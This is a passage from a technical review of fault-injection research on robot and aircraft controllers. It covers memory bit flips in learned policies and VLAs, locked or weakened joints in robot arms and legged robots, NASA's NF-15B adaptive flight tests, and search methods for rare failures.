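Most studies report damage as a bit error rate, the share of bits that flip. The same rate means many more flips in a large policy than in a small one. A rate of 1% is 32 flips in a small table of 3,200 bits, but 560 million in a VLA with 7 billion 8-bit weights. In that VLA, 300 flips would be a rate of about five in a billion.

### Learned navigation in 2021

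*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of memory errors in learned robot controllers. In one task, the controller had to cross a grid of 100 cells without entering a trap. In the other, it had to fly a simulated drone by camera for as long as possible without a collision. For the grid, the researchers tested both a small neural network and a table with a value for each move in each cell. They repeated each grid test 1,000 times and each drone test of a trained policy 100 times.

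Errors during training did more harm the later they came. When 1% of bits flipped near the start of 1,000 training episodes, the network reached 99% success and the table 95%. When the same share flipped near the end, the network reached 58% and the table 30%. The network recovered faster than the table when training continued after the errors.

Bits stuck at 1 harmed the network much more than bits stuck at 0. About 88% of its stored bits were already 0, so sticking a bit at 0 usually changed nothing, while sticking one at 1 often made a small weight large. Training still worked with 0.7% of bits stuck at 0 but was noticeably worse with 0.2% stuck at 1.

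After training, an error lasting one move had little effect in the grid, because later moves could make up for a wrong one. An error that stayed in memory did more harm. On the drone, bit flips in the weights shortened flights more than temporary flips in the image or in intermediate values, because the network uses each weight many times on every image.

The number format also affected error tolerance. Three 16-bit formats, which reserved 4, 7 or 10 bits for the whole-number part, gave equally good flights when there were no errors. The highest of those bits is worth 8, 64 or 512 respectively, so a flip can change a value far more in the format with 10 whole-number bits. The format with 4 was consistently the most tolerant, and its range was still large enough for the weights.

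Wan and colleagues tested two remedies. For a trained policy, they recorded the range of weights in each layer, widened it by 10%, and had the program skip any weight that later fell outside it. This roughly doubled the success rate in the grid, lengthened drone flights by 39%, and increased running time by less than 3%.

The range check only works if the number format can hold values that the trained weights never take. The grid network's weights ran from −3.75 to 4.06 in a format that covers about −8 to 8, so many bit flips produced values outside the weights' range. In the 8-bit scheme that Gao and colleagues use, no flip can produce a value more than about 1% beyond the largest weight in its row. A range check with a 10% margin would therefore miss almost every flip in a layer whose weights are spread evenly around zero.

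The second remedy applies during training. If the reward falls by more than 25% within 50 episodes, the program assumes a temporary fault and makes the robot try random moves more often. The exploration rate, meaning the share of random moves, changes as follows:

new rate = old rate + α · min(r, r·t/T).

Here r is the fall in reward as a fraction of the maximum, t is the episode in which the fault occurs, T is the number of episodes training normally takes to settle (100 in these tests), and α is a constant, 0.4 for the network. If the reward falls by half in episode 900, the rate rises by 0.2. In episode 50 it would rise by only 0.1, because the robot is still exploring a lot.

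When 1% of bits were flipped near the end of training, the remedy raised the network's success rate from 58% to 69%. It also made flips before episode 800 almost harmless. However, it is of little use for most of today's VLAs, which stop learning once deployed. A physical robot that responds to a memory fault by moving at random may also be dangerous.

### Robots trained jointly

*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments to robots that learn together. Each robot trains in its own surroundings and sends its weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. The grid task used twelve robots and the drone task used four.

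Errors on the server did more harm than errors on one robot. Once the server weights all twelve robots equally, an error of size d in one robot's weight shifts the average by d/12, but an error on the server reaches every robot at full size. Even so, the jointly trained robots did better under server errors than a robot trained alone did under its own errors. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of situations in the shared training.

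Averaging less often protected the robots from the server's errors, but a robot with an error of its own waited longer for correct weights.

To recover from faults during training, the program saved the server's weights after every five exchanges. If one robot's reward fell, the program copied the saved weights to that robot. If more than half of the robots did worse, it restored the server. Success in the grid stayed above 96%. After training, range checks multiplied grid success under faults by up to 3.3 and flight distance by 1.4, while adding less than 2.7% to running time. The factor of 3.3 looks large partly because ratios grow quickly when faults leave little success to start from.

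### A drone with conventional software

Hsiao, Wan and colleagues injected errors into a simulated drone that has no learned policy (*MAVFI*, 2021). Its software builds a map, plans a path and computes flight commands in separate stages. The researchers assumed that error-correcting memory protects stored data, so they instead flipped one bit during one processor instruction per flight.

| Surroundings | Success without errors (%) | With one flip (%) | With a flip and the better detector (%) |
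|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100.0 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Farm | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Few obstacles | 95.0 | 88.3 | 95.0 |
| Many obstacles | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.7 |

Each figure for flights without memory errors comes from 100 flights, and each figure for flights with them comes from 300. With samples of this size, the measured drop of 9.7 points among many obstacles could reflect a true drop of anywhere from about 1 to 18 points.

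Errors in planning and control mattered more than errors in mapping. If a bit flip makes one occupied cell of the map look empty, the neighbouring cells still mark the obstacle, but a wrong waypoint sends the drone the wrong way. The better detector was a small neural network that had learned how waypoints, speeds and other intermediate results normally change together. When these values changed in an unusual way, the drone recomputed its flight command. A policy that turns images directly into commands has no waypoints to monitor, so this method would need changes to protect a VLA.

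### Large models and selected flips

Newer robots run far larger models. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent in the computer game Minecraft that uses a language model to write the plan and a smaller learned controller to carry it out. The researchers injected errors into the arithmetic rather than the stored weights, because low voltage also slows circuits, and a slow circuit may deliver a wrong result. Both models tolerated error rates up to about 10^−7, but between there and 10^−3 the controller did much better than the planner. Xie and colleagues trace the planner's weakness to a few unusually large values inside the language model. A later step rescales all values together, so an error among the large ones distorts the rest.

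In August 2026, Gao and colleagues published what they believe is the first study of bit flips in the stored weights of vision-language-action models (VLAs). They compared random flips with flips that a program had chosen because they were harmful. All the models used 8-bit weights.

| Policy and task set | Runs per condition | Success without flips (%) | With selected flips (%) | With random flips (%) |
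|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated LIBERO-Spatial | 50 | 88 | 0 (3 flips) | 80 (300 flips) |
| π0, simulated LIBERO-Object | 30 | 86.7 | 3.3 (100 flips) | 70 (100 flips) |
| π0.5, simulated LIBERO-Spatial | 30 | 93.3 | 0 (300 flips) | 96.7 (300 flips) |
| π0.5, physical arm putting a block in a bowl | 20 | 70 | 0 (100 flips) | 80 (100 flips) |

Three selected bit flips stopped OpenVLA from completing any task. Over five sets of 300 random flips, it averaged 90% success, so the 80% in the table is probably due to chance. In three other sets of simulated tasks, one to five selected flips reduced success to zero, and one was enough for the longest tasks.

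The number of bit flips needed to disable a policy varied with how the policy produces its commands. One to five selected flips disabled OpenVLA, which picks each dimension of a command from a list of 256 values, and a variant that computes the command directly. π0 and π0.5, which start from random numbers and refine them in several steps, needed about 100 to 300 flips. Nobody has shown that the refinement is the reason, since the models also differ in size and training. The counts are upper limits, because a future search may find a smaller set of flips that works. For π0, one search needed about 1,000 flips and a better one needed about 100.

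Gao and colleagues describe the change that three bit flips caused in OpenVLA's commands as modest, and attribute the failures to errors that build up over about 200 steps. Build-up surely contributes, but the change was 0.105 per step, or about 60% of the size of a normal command (about 0.169). An arm with errors that large in every command would probably fail a short task as well.

The physical arm had no successes in 20 attempts with the selected flips, compared with 14 without flips and 16 with random flips. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the random flips matched the selected ones only in number. They were spread over all eight bit positions and changed a weight by 32 steps on average, while most of the selected flips changed it by 128. Some of the gap may therefore come from the size of the changes rather than the choice of weights. These runs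 measured only task success, not safety.

### Average damage and worst-case damage

An average over random bit flips measures the effect of accidental memory errors, but not of deliberate attacks. The OpenVLA results show that neither the average nor the worst case can be inferred from the other.

Some single bits may be critical, meaning that flipping any one of them makes the policy fail. The five random sets contained 1,500 flips in total, and none of the sets disabled the policy. With 95% confidence, this puts the share of critical bits below about 0.2%. That limit still allows for more than 100 million critical bits among the 56 billion.

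The worst case is just as uninformative about accidents. Finding three bits that disable a policy together does not show how many other such combinations exist, so it gives no probability that a random error will hit one. Anyone quoting the 88% to 0% result as a failure rate for robots with ageing memory would be misusing it. (Methods for finding critical faults of all kinds belong to automated search.)

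Calculating a fleet's failure rate from even the average also requires the number of bit flips per robot per year, which these experiments do not measure.

### Protections and their cost

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data and can usually use them to find and repair a single flipped bit in each block. Gao and colleagues estimate that storing one check byte per eight data bytes would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory for a VLA with 7 billion 8-bit weights. The checks also take time.

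*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for image classifiers that needs no extra memory. It uses the lowest bit of each 32-bit weight as a check, set so that the weight contains an even number of 1s. If the number is later odd, the program replaces the weight with zero, which does little harm because most weights are close to zero. With this check, the classifiers tolerated error rates up to 1,000 times higher. The tests left out flips of the top exponent bit, which do the most damage, though the check would detect a single flip there too. It misses two flips in the same weight. In an 8-bit weight, changing the lowest bit shifts the value by a whole step, so using that bit as a check may reduce accuracy.

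| Protection | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range check on weights (Wan and colleagues, 2021) | Under 3% more running time | Misses errors within the normal range |
| Check in the lowest bit (Baradaran and colleagues) | No extra memory; the checksum method they compare it with needs 25% more | Misses an even number of flips in a weight |
| Error-correcting memory (Gao and colleagues) | About 0.9 GB for 7 billion 8-bit weights | Doesn't correct errors in arithmetic |
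| Monitoring intermediate results (Hsiao and colleagues) | At most 0.0062% more computing time for the better detector | Needs results with a known normal pattern |
| Three computers that vote (Hsiao and colleagues) | Flight time 1.06 or 1.91 times as long, depending on the drone | Adds weight and power use |

Repeated computation burdens small machines most. In the joint-training study, Wan and colleagues estimate that using three computers reduces safe flight distance by 9.3% for a larger simulated drone and by 87.8% for a small DJI Spark. These figures and the flight times in the table come from a performance model, not from flights. A wheeled robot or a fixed arm can carry a second computer more easily. Each repeated computation also needs separate memory, because three computations that use the same corrupted weight will agree on the same wrong command.

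Protecting only some of the weights can work for some policies. One policy failed after three bit flips selected by a program. With 3.1% of its weights protected, it still succeeded 60% of the time after 100 flips, which the program newly selected from the unprotected weights. With a random 3% protected, it succeeded only 10% of the time after three flips. Partial protection failed for π0, even when it covered 14% of the weights in the part that generates actions. Developers should therefore test partial protection on each type of policy. Any alarm can also hand control to a fallback controller.

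### How closely software flips match hardware errors

Both navigation studies by Wan and colleagues cite measurements from earlier work on a real 28-nanometre chip for small neural networks as validation of their injection method. Those measurements support the general method but don't show how either robot's policy behaves on faulty hardware. Xie and colleagues calculated their error patterns from a detailed design of a 22-nanometre circuit at different voltages, which is more specific but is not a hardware measurement.

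*BERRY* (2023) trains drone policies to tolerate bit errors and evaluates them on error patterns recorded from several chips. These patterns are closer to real memory than the usual random errors, which are scattered evenly, because some of the recorded errors line up in columns of the memory. The policies remained more robust across the recorded patterns. At a low voltage that made 0.025% of bits wrong, the drone used 15.62% less flight energy than at 1 volt, so accepting some errors to save energy may be sensible.

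The injected error rates need as much scrutiny as the patterns. According to *FRL-FI*, conventional computers typically require fewer than one wrong bit in 10^15, while memory at very low voltage can exceed one in 100. At the first rate, a VLA with 56 billion stored bits would contain 0.00006 wrong bits on average. Results at a 1% error rate therefore apply to chips run at very low voltage to save energy, and hardly at all to robots with ordinary, working memory.

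For vision-language-action models (VLAs), it has not been tested whether injected errors match those caused by real hardware faults. In the experiment on the physical arm, a collaborator used software to write the altered weights into the policy, and Gao and colleagues leave open whether hardware faults could produce the same set of errors.

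## Experiments with damaged joints and control surfaces

A jammed gear changes only the movement that follows a policy's output, whereas a corrupted weight changes the output itself. In the notation of the control cycle, damage to the body replaces δ, the physics that turns an action into the next state, while command noise replaces the action aₜ. A policy controlling a damaged arm can therefore knock the cup over even when its command would be right for a healthy arm.

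Damage also persists, whereas random errors in commands partly cancel out. An arm with a locked joint makes the same kind of wrong movement every time. A policy that uses only the latest observation has no record that its previous command failed, so it may repeat that command until the run ends.

### Simple models of joint faults

For a small movement, the gripper's displacement is roughly the sum of what the joints contribute:

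Δx ≈ Σ Jⱼ·Δqⱼ

Here Δqⱼ is the angle through which joint j turns, and Jⱼ is the distance and direction the gripper moves per unit of that angle. If a joint locks, its term in the sum becomes zero. If that joint should have turned 0.02 radians, a gripper 60 centimetres from the joint's axis misses its target by 1.2 centimetres, while one 10 centimetres away misses by 2 millimetres. The harm from a lock therefore depends on how much the task uses the joint and how far the joint moves the gripper per unit of rotation.

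In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), Jo, Kwon and colleagues injected the first three faults below into a simulated arm. The fourth comes from *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of legged robots that also handle objects.

| Fault | Model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Locked joint | qₜ = q₀ | The joint keeps its starting angle q₀ for the whole run |
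| Restricted joint | q₀ − r·s/2 ≤ qₜ ≤ q₀ + r·s/2 | s is the joint's full range, and r is the share of it that remains |
| Added friction | τ′ = τ − c·f·sign(q̇) | f is the normal dry friction, c multiplies it, and a joint at rest stays there until the torque τ on it exceeds c·f |
| Weakened motor | τ′ = k·τ | k runs from 1 (healthy) to 0 (no torque) |

For a joint that normally turns through 300 degrees, an r of 0.05 leaves 7.5 degrees of motion in each direction. Enough friction stops a joint from moving at all, so the third fault can turn into the first.

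*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) explains that a joint without power turns freely under gravity and outside loads. An arm holding up a cup will therefore drop it if the elbow motor dies, but it can keep the cup up if the elbow locks instead.

### One faulty joint at a time

Jo and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, on four sets of LIBERO tasks. Each condition had 2,000 runs, 50 for each of 40 tasks. The simulated arm was a Franka Panda with seven joints, numbered from 0 at the base to 6 next to the gripper.

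π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs without a fault and averaged 48.4% with one joint locked. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95.8% to 42.3%. The table gives success rates for π0.5 with and without J-PARC, a correction module that the same team developed.

| Faulty joint | Locked (%) | Locked, with J-PARC (%) | Friction × 150 (%) | Friction × 300 (%) | Friction × 300, with J-PARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
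| 0 | 57.4 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 84.6 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Average | 48.4 | 55.2 | 61.4 | 55.1 | 59.2 |

The average for locked joints hides differences between joints that would matter to a robot's owner. Joint 1 moves the arm mainly up and down, and many tasks are impossible for any controller when it is locked. Many runs in preliminary checks of joint 3 were also nearly impossible or unstable. Excluding these two joints, the average under a lock is 66.7%. The overall average also gives every joint the same weight, although joints in a real arm may not wear out equally often.

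Restricting a joint's range was only somewhat milder than locking it. π0.5 averaged 61.3% with 5% of the range left and 56.6% with 3%.

Jo and colleagues argue that added friction leaves every position within reach, so a drop in success must come from the mismatch between commands and movements. Their results for joint 1 support this. Success fell steadily as friction increased, but π0.5 still completed 34% of its runs at 300 times the normal friction, compared with none when the joint was locked, so the joint must have been moving despite the friction.

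The results for joints 4, 5 and 6 are harder to interpret. At every level of friction, the success rate was within about two points of the rate with the joint locked, and doubling the friction made almost no difference. Perhaps the friction was so strong that these joints barely moved, so the friction test largely repeated the lock test. Comparing the commanded and actual joint angles would show whether this happened.

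Jo and colleagues trained π0.5 with RobustVLA, Guo and colleagues' method for making policies tolerate disturbed inputs and commands. Averaged over the joints, the retrained policy's success rate was 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than the original's at all six fault strengths. The arm's states under command noise also differed clearly from its states with a locked joint, so training with noise exposed the policy to different conditions.

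The other remedy corrected each movement separately. A program received the true identity of the locked joint and calculated how the remaining joints could bring the gripper closest to its commanded position. The average success rate with a locked joint was 46.8%, slightly lower than without the program. Jo and colleagues suggest that although each correction reduced the immediate error, the corrections gradually bent the arm into postures unlike those in the policy's training.

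Removing a fault did not always restore success. In a separate test, the joint locked for a set number of steps and then became free. The longer the lock lasted, the less often the policy completed the task once the joint was free. Part of the decline may be due to lost time, if the steps under the fault counted towards a run's time limit. A control run with a healthy arm held still for the same number of steps would separate the effect of lost time from that of an unfamiliar position.

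### How J-PARC corrects the commands

J-PARC stands for Joint-level Physical-fault Aware Residual Calibrator. It adjusts the policy's commands without changing the policy's weights:

1. The policy outputs its next eight commands. Each consists of three numbers for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.
2. A small network takes the changes in joint angles over the last six steps and computes a summary of the fault. Its training taught it to detect whether a joint was faulty and, if so, which one.
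3. A second network takes this summary, the arm's current state, the eight commands and a record of the last six steps. It outputs three corrections for each command.
4. The module adds the corrections to the three movement numbers and leaves rotation and the gripper alone. Changing the rotation could make the other joints rearrange themselves unnecessarily.
5. The arm carries out the corrected commands one at a time, and the module adds each step to its record.

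To train the second network, Jo and colleagues paired a healthy run with a run under a lock from the same starting state. Let xᵢ be the gripper's position in the faulty run at step i, and hᵢ its position in the healthy run. If xᵢ is within 2 centimetres of hᵢ₊₁, the next healthy position, the target correction is zero. Otherwise the target movement command is

α·(hᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ), with α = |a| / |hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ|,

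where |a| is the size of the policy's own movement command. The factor α converts a distance into command units. For example, if a command of 0.3 moves the healthy gripper 1 centimetre, and the faulty gripper is 3 centimetres from the next healthy position, the target is a command of 0.9 towards that position. The network learns to output the difference between the target and the policy's command.

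J-PARC raised average success with a locked joint by 6.8 points for π0.5 and 4.5 for OpenVLA-OFT. Without a fault, success changed by only 0.4 points for either policy. The module also helped with joint friction, although the only faults in its training were locked joints.

With joint 2 locked, J-PARC raised the completion rate from 37.5% to 56.1%. This suggests more strongly than the friction tests do that the policy had been failing at feasible tasks, because J-PARC completed the extra runs with the same joint locked. J-PARC made almost no difference when joint 1 or joint 3 was locked, and its training data did not include those locks.

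Correction helped even when the module had no information about which joint was faulty. Across the five joints used in training, π0.5 succeeded in 66.7% of runs on its own. A version of J-PARC without the fault summary or the record of past steps reached 71.1%. Adding the summary brought this to 72.3%, and adding the record brought it to 76.2%.

Jo and colleagues trained a separate module for each policy and each of the four task sets, using fault-free runs of those tasks as a guide. The gains are therefore evidence that J-PARC can help a damaged arm with familiar tasks, but not that it would help with new ones. Jo and colleagues also measured only task success. A correction that pushes harder against a jam might complete more tasks but also break more safety rules.

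The team also tested a physical WidowX AI arm that had to pick up a bowl and move it. With joint 4 or joint 5 locked, π0.5 failed in all trials, while π0.5 with J-PARC succeeded in most. These descriptions are too vague to give a success rate. In simulation, π0.5 lost only about ten points when the joints with the same numbers were locked, but the arms and tasks were different, so comparing the results does not measure the gap between simulation and hardware.

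### Faults in a piloted aircraft

NASA had injected faults into a much larger machine in 2006, the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with two extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of its wings. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes how two test pilots flew it with simulated damage.

The pilot's stick movements set a desired response, and conventional software calculated how the control surfaces should move to produce it. A neural network then added a correction. This network was tiny compared with a VLA. For each direction of rotation, it multiplied six to ten inputs by adjustable weights and added the results. It changed these weights in flight whenever the difference between the desired and actual response exceeded a threshold, whereas π0.5 kept its weights fixed throughout the joint-fault tests.

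The first fault imitated a jammed stabilator. The NF-15B has two of these tail surfaces, which provide most of its control over pitch (nose up or down) and roll (one wing up, the other down). Software held the left stabilator at a constant angle instead of passing on the usual commands. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain that a pitch command then had half its normal effect and also made the aircraft roll. They measured more roll than pitch in response.

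The engineers tested the surface at its trim angle, which is the angle it already had in steady flight, and at 2 and 4 degrees away from trim. Records show that the fault took effect. In the 4-degree case, the left stabilator went from 3.3 to −0.7 degrees. The right one moved by 3 degrees to make up for the lost pitch control, and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, each moved by more than 5.5 degrees to keep the wings level.

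The second fault made the aircraft less stable. Normally, the canards move in response to the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and this movement keeps the aircraft stable. Software multiplied the response by a number m:

canard command = m × normal response to the angle of attack.

The canards worked normally with m at 1, stopped responding at 0, and moved the wrong way at negative values, which tended to worsen disturbances. The 2006 flights went as far as −0.5, and later flights reached −1.75.

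Neither fault damaged any hardware. The crew selected each fault from a cockpit menu, and switching off the research system restored normal control of the surfaces.

### Protecting the crew

The network ran on a single computer without a backup, so a fault could cause it to send dangerous commands. Larson, Burken and colleagues write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that their main worry was a "hardover", a sudden command that drives a surface far in one direction and keeps it there. The aircraft's conventional controller, which had four redundant channels, served as the fallback.

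At first, the fallback took over when the aircraft exceeded fixed limits on quantities such as speed, rotation or acceleration. Simulation showed this was too late. After a hardover in pitch, the system disengaged at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

The engineers therefore added a limiter that monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. The limiter kept each command within a window around the current one, and the window could move only slowly. Small corrections within the window could be made at full speed, while larger changes had to be gradual enough for the window to keep up. A command that reached the edge had to slow down, and if it stayed there, the fallback took over. In the same simulated hardover, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

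Larson and colleagues then used fault injection to decide which manoeuvres were safe to fly. They simulated each one repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If the predicted load on any part exceeded 80% of its design limit, the crew flew the manoeuvre only if further simulation with recorded pilot inputs gave acceptable loads.

Preparing a test could take up to 14 switch and button presses. The control room approved each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards. Pilots started with the mildest faults. During formation flight they stayed two aircraft widths from the other aircraft, farther than normal, in case the system disengaged unexpectedly. Measured loads in the 2006 flights mostly stayed below 70% of the design limit, with a few peaks of up to 84% on the ailerons.

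### What simulation predicted and what happened

Simulation closely matched the aircraft's response to the frozen stabilator but did not predict how well the pilots would cope. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable), a standard formula for estimating pilot ratings from flight measurements gave 8.4 for the surface frozen at trim. The two pilots' actual ratings for this fault without adaptation ranged from 3 to 6.

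With no fault, both pilots rated fine control during formation flight at 2. With the fault, Pilot A rated it 5 the first time and 3 on a later flight, after learning to push the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. The table lists both pilots' ratings for this task.

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
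| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Practice could have produced some of the improvement, because the pilots normally flew each fault without adaptation first and then with it. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the severe faults, without first getting used to mild ones.

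Adaptation improved the pitch response in some flights. With the surface 2 degrees from trim, pilot A found the aircraft quicker to respond, and measurements confirmed this. A pitch command also produced about 30% less unwanted roll. For pilot B, however, adaptation led to a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the aircraft responds out of step with the pilot's corrections and each new correction adds to the swing. The direction of the oscillation depended on the task, and it tended to be in pitch when the pilots tracked another aircraft through a tight turn.

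Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem to the thresholds that stopped the network from learning from small errors. The engineers had set each threshold at 120% of the error in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft. During the oscillation, roll errors stayed below the threshold. Meanwhile, one of the network's pitch weights had grown and was distorting the roll response. In a model of the aircraft, increasing a single roll weight fixed the distortion, but the threshold had prevented that change in flight.

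With the canard fault, a multiplier of −0.5 reduced the aircraft's stability less than the simulation predicted, which left the network little to improve. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports clearer benefits from later flights at −1.5. Without adaptation, the aircraft could have lost another 18% of its pitch control before becoming unstable, compared with about 44% with adaptation.

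However, the network's weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5. The changes strengthened the control response further, which could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. A result for a controller that learns in flight therefore applies to the weights it had at that moment. Testers need to start two runs with the same weights to compare them fairly.

### The redesigned network

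In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues tested a revised network on the same aircraft. The original network took the conventional controller's error correction as an input and also learned from the same error, so its weights tended to grow in one direction and make the controls too sensitive. The revision removed that input and replaced the many thresholds with one for each direction of rotation. It also slowed learning during large stick movements, shrank the weights slightly at each update, and changed how the network handled sideslip.

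In one test, the pilot rolled the aircraft from one bank angle to another with the left stabilator frozen at trim. The error in roll rate peaked at about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, at about the same level or higher with the original network, and at 7 degrees per second with the revised network. The average rating for fine control in formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with the revised one.

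These averages rest on very few ratings. The 5 matches the average of pilot A's 3 and pilot B's 7 for roll. Using pilot B's 4 for pitch instead would give 3.5, and the original network would then seem to have helped. Burken and colleagues accept that a firm conclusion would need more ratings. The measured roll errors are better evidence, but they come from the same fault that prompted the redesign. Bomben and colleagues had already noted that the original system needed a lot of tuning, which is at odds with the aim of handling unforeseen damage.

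Larson and colleagues also took the pilot's recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements from a flight of the revised system and fed them into the simulator. The simulated aircraft responded almost exactly as the real one had, which is good evidence that the aircraft model is accurate. The comparison can't show whether simulation would predict a pilot-induced oscillation, because the pilot's reactions came from the recording.

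### Legged robots with failed motors

Legged robots must keep their balance while adapting to a fault. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* trains a policy for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot, to keep walking after a motor loses power. The simulated tests included uneven terrain, but the physical tests took place only on flat ground.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers more severe faults on a smaller four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in simulation and on hardware. In the worst case, two legs fail and the robot has to drag its body. In that case, training drops the reward for keeping the body level and at a normal height. A single score could not fairly compare dragging with ordinary walking, and a tester would have to decide in advance whether dragging counts as task success, a safety violation or both.

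*FT-WBC* trains mainly with weakened motors but also evaluates locked joints, so it tests whether tolerance of one fault carries over to another. During training, most faulty runs weaken all three joints of one leg, and severe weakening becomes more common as training proceeds. The study imitates a lock by keeping the joint's position command within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed angle. This limits only the command, so the robot's weight may still push the joint further.

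### Which faults a working machine can imitate

The easiest faults to imitate safely are those that software can switch on and off while the hardware stays intact.

| Fault | Imitation on a working machine | What the imitation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed joint or surface | Hold its position command constant | The greater holding force of a real jam, and any broken parts |
| Restricted joint | Limit its position commands | Impact against a damaged part |
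| Weak or dead motor | Reduce its torque, or set it to zero | Overheating and irregular power |
| Worn joint | Subtract extra friction from the motor's torque | Uneven sticking and further wear |
| Reduced stability | Change a feedback setting, as with the canards | Lost lift, extra drag and weakened structure |
| Cracked link or missing surface | None that software can fully reverse | |

A fault that software can reverse may still be unsafe in some parts of the machine. Jo and colleagues locked only joints 4 and 5 of the physical arm because faults in the other joints made the task nearly impossible or put the hardware at risk. On the NF-15B, an overloaded aileron was fairly safe because its motor gave way before the structure could break, but an overloaded stabilator could suffer structural damage.

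Removing the fault can be dangerous too. NASA froze the stabilator no more than 4 degrees from trim because a sudden return to normal control from a larger angle could have jolted the aircraft too violently. At 20,000 feet, the pilots had room to recover. A heavy walking robot that loses power in one leg may hit the ground before anyone can restore the motor, so the test also needs something to catch the robot.

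## Automated search for rare failures

Tests on a physical arm or aircraft cover a handful of faults. Even in simulation, there are far more possible faults than testers could try. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues counted the places where memory errors could strike two driving networks. The larger network is from Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research system that steers a simulated car using camera images. This network has 21,268,928 weights of 32 bits each, so there are about 681 million possible single bit flips. Testing each one in a one-minute simulated drive would take about 1,300 years in total.

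For two flips in the same weight, they list 21.1 billion sites, but this counts each pair of bits twice, once in each order. There are about 10.5 billion different pairs, and testing them all on one stretch of road in one kind of weather would take about 20,000 years of drives.

A tester may want to find some of the dangerous faults so that developers can fix them, or to estimate how often the robot will fail in use. The tester can find failures by concentrating on whatever conditions look most dangerous, but estimating a rate also requires knowing how common those conditions are. If a search produces 100 crashes in 1,000 runs, the robot's crash rate in use is still unknown, because the search concentrated on dangerous conditions.

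### A score that a search can lower

A pass or fail verdict gives a search nothing to follow until the first failure. Testers therefore score each run by how close it came to breaking a rule. Suppose an arm must stay at least 5 centimetres from a dummy hand, and dₜ is the distance at step t. The score is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = minₜ (dₜ − 5 cm).

A negative score means the arm broke the rule. If there are several rules, the tester divides each margin by a typical size, so that centimetres and newtons become comparable, and uses the smallest result as the score.

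A simple search then works as follows:

1. Choose the settings of a fault, such as a camera delay of 0.2 seconds that starts 3 seconds into the run.
2. Run the simulation and compute the score.
3. Change one setting slightly and run it again.
4. Keep the change if the score fell, and undo it otherwise.
5. Stop when the score is negative or the time runs out.

Suppose the arm's closest approach is 9 centimetres with the original delay and 8 with a delay of 0.3 seconds. Starting the delay half a second later, as the arm passes the hand, reduces the distance to 6 centimetres, and lengthening the delay to 0.4 seconds then reduces it to 4. The scores for the four runs are 4, 3, 1 and −1, and this steady fall is grounds for continuing the search in the same direction. Pass/fail verdicts alone would not distinguish the first three runs, because all three pass.

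This search can get stuck at settings where every small change raises the score, even though a large change would lower it. Evolutionary search reduces that risk by running a population of tests with different settings. It keeps the most damaging tests, combines their settings, adds random changes and repeats the process.

In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos used an evolutionary search on a simulated convoy in which one vehicle follows another. The search varied the driving scenario and the start, length and size of GPS faults. It scored each run against one without a fault, so a vehicle that barely finished counted as closer to failure than one that finished cleanly. It also favoured variety, which kept the population from filling with copies of one failure. In the last generation, a position error of 1.1 metres that grew by 0.1 metres per second was enough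 to make the follower fail.

The score limits what a search can find. Hickey and Vlahopoulos combined several measures, including deviation from the path, excess speed and jerky movement. A score based on path deviation alone would not guide the search toward faults that make the follower stop partway along its path.

### Fuzzing a drone's motion sensors

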